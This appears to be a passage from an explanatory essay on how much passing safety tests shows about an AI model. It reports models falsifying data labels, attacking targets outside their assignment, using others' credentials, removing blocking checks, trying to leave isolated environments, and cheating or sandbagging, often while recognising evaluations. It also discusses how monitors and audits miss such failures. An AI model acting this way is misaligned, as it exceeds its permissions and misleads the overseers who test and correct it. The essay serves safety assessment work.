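| 1 | 0.0030 | 0.0003 |
| 0.9 | 0.0033 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.0030 |
| 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.30 |

A test that exposes one failure in ten is therefore worth about a tenth of a perfect test. When d is 0.001, a system that always fails would pass 1,000 tests in a row with probability 0.37, so the cut cannot exclude it. The upper probability falls below 1 only after 2,995 passes, and matching the result of 1,000 perfect tests takes about a million.

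These figures also assume that the assessor knows d. If she knows only that it lies between 0.01 and 0.9, she has to use 0.01, which gives 0.30 after 1,000 passes. She could estimate d by planting faults and counting how many the tests expose, but the faults she plants may be easier to find than the real ones.

### Failures that tests never expose

Tests that are good at exposing most failures may still have no chance of exposing one particular kind. Consider the hypothesis that a system passes every test and then fails in use. Suppose the probability of this hidden-failure hypothesis ranges from 0.001 to 0.05 across an assessor's credal set. Suppose also that, conditional on the hypothesis being false, every member of the set has the same assumptions: the tests are perfect, the chance of failure is the same in testing as in use, and that chance has a uniform prior.

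The probability of 1,000 passes in a row is 1 in 1,001 under the uniform prior and 1 under the hidden-failure hypothesis. Conditioning on the passes therefore multiplies the odds on hidden failure by 1,001, and the range of probabilities for hidden failure moves from [0.001, 0.05] to about [0.50, 0.98]. The next table shows the probability that the system fails the first time someone uses it, for the members at each end of that range.

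| Passes so far | Hidden failure starts at 0.001 | Hidden failure starts at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.998 |

The first few passes are reassuring because they are strong evidence against a high rate of ordinary failures. With each later pass, a flawless record becomes more surprising unless there is something the tests can't detect.

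This alarming result is largely due to the uniform prior, which gave a flawless record a low probability. If flawless tests were also certain under the alternative to hidden failure, the range would stay at [0.001, 0.05]. In an intermediate case, where the alternative gives a probability of one half to the system having no faults and spreads the rest uniformly, the odds on hidden failure about double and the range becomes [0.002, 0.095]. But no alternative can give the passes a probability above 1, so they can only raise each member's probability of hidden failure or leave it unchanged.

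The alpha-cut cannot discard a member that gives hidden failure probability 1, because that member also gave the record probability 1. In the example with the uniform prior, the rule even makes the result worse. With α at 0.05, it discards the members with the most confidence in the tests, those whose initial probability of hidden failure was below about 0.0016, because they gave the record the lowest probability. The range for hidden failure then becomes [0.61, 0.98] instead of [0.50, 0.98].

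### Rare conditions and changed use

If a system fails only in a condition that arises once in 10,000 uses, there is about a 90% chance that 1,000 representative tests will never include that condition. Testers can create the condition on purpose, but only if they have thought of it.

Small differences in an AI model's instructions can greatly change its failure rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an experiment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. From those 20,000 runs alone, an alpha-cut at 0.05 would put the upper probability of falsification at 0.00015, but the rate with the original prompt was about eleven times that.

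The same document describes a test in which models could cheat on very hard hacking problems by attacking a decoy server. Astra never did so, while its predecessor attacked the decoy in 55.4% of cases. Yet the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 simulated hacking tasks when the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked such targets in 2 of 500 tasks. AISI adds that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so it is unclear whether it would do the same in reality. OpenAI warns that a zero attack rate on the decoys does not show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

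Tests can also fail to rule out the worst case when a model's use changes. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, and a monitor flagged no actions at the highest severity level. If the tasks were independent and the monitor missed nothing, an alpha-cut at 0.05 would give an upper probability of 0.000055 per task for such an action. If the monitor catches only one in ten such actions, the figure is 0.00055. Neither figure covers customers who give the model different kinds of work, and OpenAI treats the simulation mainly as evidence about use inside the company.

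### Models that recognise evaluations

An AI model can also fail to show a problem because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Its effect on d depends on how often the model recognises a test and what it then does.

Models now often recognise tests. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Excluding runs in which a model mentions a test therefore removes only a small share of the runs in which it recognises one.

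Suppose a model has an 80% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, and always behaves well when it does. If the tests it doesn't recognise are perfect, d is 0.2, and 1,000 passes give an upper probability of 0.015 under the alpha-cut. That is five times the figure for perfect tests but still informative. It is much worse if all the tests share a feature that lets the model recognise them, because then a thousand passes may be no more informative than one. Anthropic had this concern about Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. According to a passage quoted in Willison (2025), the company withheld the full results of a set of extreme scenarios because they were variants of only three stories and the model had probably recognised them throughout.

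The most serious failures may be the hardest to test for. *Evaluation Awareness*, a separate digest with the same title as the IAPS page, summarises Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview. In about 29% of transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it was considering whether it was being tested, mostly without saying so. It clearly voiced suspicion mainly in extreme scenarios, such as one where it was told that a misaligned AI had stolen it, and in scenarios designed to look like tests.

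Training can make this worse. The forum overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20% to 80% on one set of test scenarios during the later stages of training, which had used very similar scenarios. Training a model on scenarios like those in the tests may therefore raise the pass rate while lowering d.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured this by telling models, in one added line, that a task which tempted them to cheat belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 57% to 53% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, and from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2. If the rate without the line were the rate in real use, a test labelled as one would show about 93% of the real rate for Fable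 5.1 but only 21% for Fable 5.2. This is a rough guide at best, since the task was an obvious trap even without the line, and peralice calls the work very tentative. However, Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, after hardly ever cheating in most of the environments peralice had built to detect it.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared six models' behaviour in similar real situations with their behaviour in a safety test, which checked whether a model respects a warning or restriction encountered during a task. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Their outputs expressed awareness of being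 tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

The models' beliefs about the test's purpose mattered more than knowing that it was a test. Infobae reports a success rate of 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen also found that only telling an agent about the evaluation had no significant effect, whereas telling it the right purpose and telling it the wrong one moved the results in opposite directions.

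Evaluation awareness therefore doesn't prove hidden failure, and it can make a model look less safe than it is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six open-weight models, likewise argues against treating evaluation awareness as a single quantity. But when a model has passed every test, an assessor should worry only about errors that make it look safer than it is, and the comparison of the six models doesn't rule out a different model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. The match between test cases and real ones was also approximate.

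OpenAI reports that Apollo likewise did not consider low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Apollo's reasons were that testing lasted three days and that the model, at its highest reasoning setting, voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples. *igor ivanov s shortform* quotes a passage from Anthropic's documentation showing that Apollo had earlier reached much the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6.

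### Confidence in AI safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ask how confident a decision-maker can be in such an argument in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. Their example is a claim that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, because the model is unable to help attackers.

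They took a fragment of this case with seven components, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, an assessor needs about 99.3% confidence in each component. Multiplying the seven probabilities shows this, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. Dividing the permitted 5% doubt equally among the components gives a similar result, with about 0.7% doubt for each.

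Hidden failure easily uses up this allowance. If one component is that the tests would have revealed any dangerous ability, and an assessor gives hidden failure a probability of 0.05, then adding up the doubts leaves none of the allowance for the other six components. For an argument about ability, a hidden failure would be a model deliberately doing badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, can sandbag without its monitors noticing, but this does not show that it would do so unprompted.

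Barrett and colleagues doubt that assessors can often justify 99.3% confidence, especially where a component depends on uncertain future events. They note that their seven components were independent and all necessary, and that several different arguments for the same claim might support higher confidence. For example, if two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. But two sets of tests are not independent in this sense if the model can recognise both.

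To make the component probabilities reproducible, they propose a version of the Delphi method in which a panel of language models, rather than human experts, makes and revises the estimates. This may help different assessors reach the same number, but the number will be wrong each time if the models' estimates all leave out the same way in which tests can mislead. They also recommend bringing in outside challengers to find flaws in the argument, which addresses this problem more directly.

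### Evidence against hidden failure

Lowering the probability of a hidden failure from 0.05 to 0.001 requires evidence that is about 53 times as likely without a hidden failure as with one. Suppose an audit finds a hidden failure nine times in ten when there is one, and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability falls from 0.05 to about 0.005. For the probability to fall to 0.001, the audit would have to find such failures 98% of the time.

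Some audits find serious problems that ordinary tests might miss. According to Infobae, OpenAI gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave an isolated environment and fabricating records. But we can't tell from these findings how many problems the audits missed.

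A second approach is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, a judge compared each simulated run with the real one and picked the simulated run as real 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. But the judge was Astra's predecessor, and Astra may detect simulations more often. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of simulated runs, compared with 0.76% for the mix of models that produced the original runs. Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that one generation of models may recognise an environment that seemed realistic to the previous one.

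Researchers can also suppress a model's internal representations of being in a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6 before running its behavioural tests again. If the model had behaved just as well, that would have been some evidence against hidden failure. But thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions. Anthropic suggests another explanation, that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would help it in real use too. The suppression also had little effect on awareness that the model did not voice, so even an unchanged result would have been hard to interpret.

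The most direct evidence comes from use. A system that fails in every use would be noticed immediately. One that fails in a thousandth of uses has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 uses without a failure, so the assessor needs a long record of use, starting where a failure would do limited harm. The detection probability also matters here, because somebody has to notice the failures. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's work with tools, but found that the model's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour.

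Outside assessors can investigate d as well as the pass rate. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research organisation agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR and Goodfire as further assessors of its models, safeguards and monitoring. If the assessors found that the tests reliably expose failures planted by people outside the developer's control, that would support a higher value of d than another thousand passes could.
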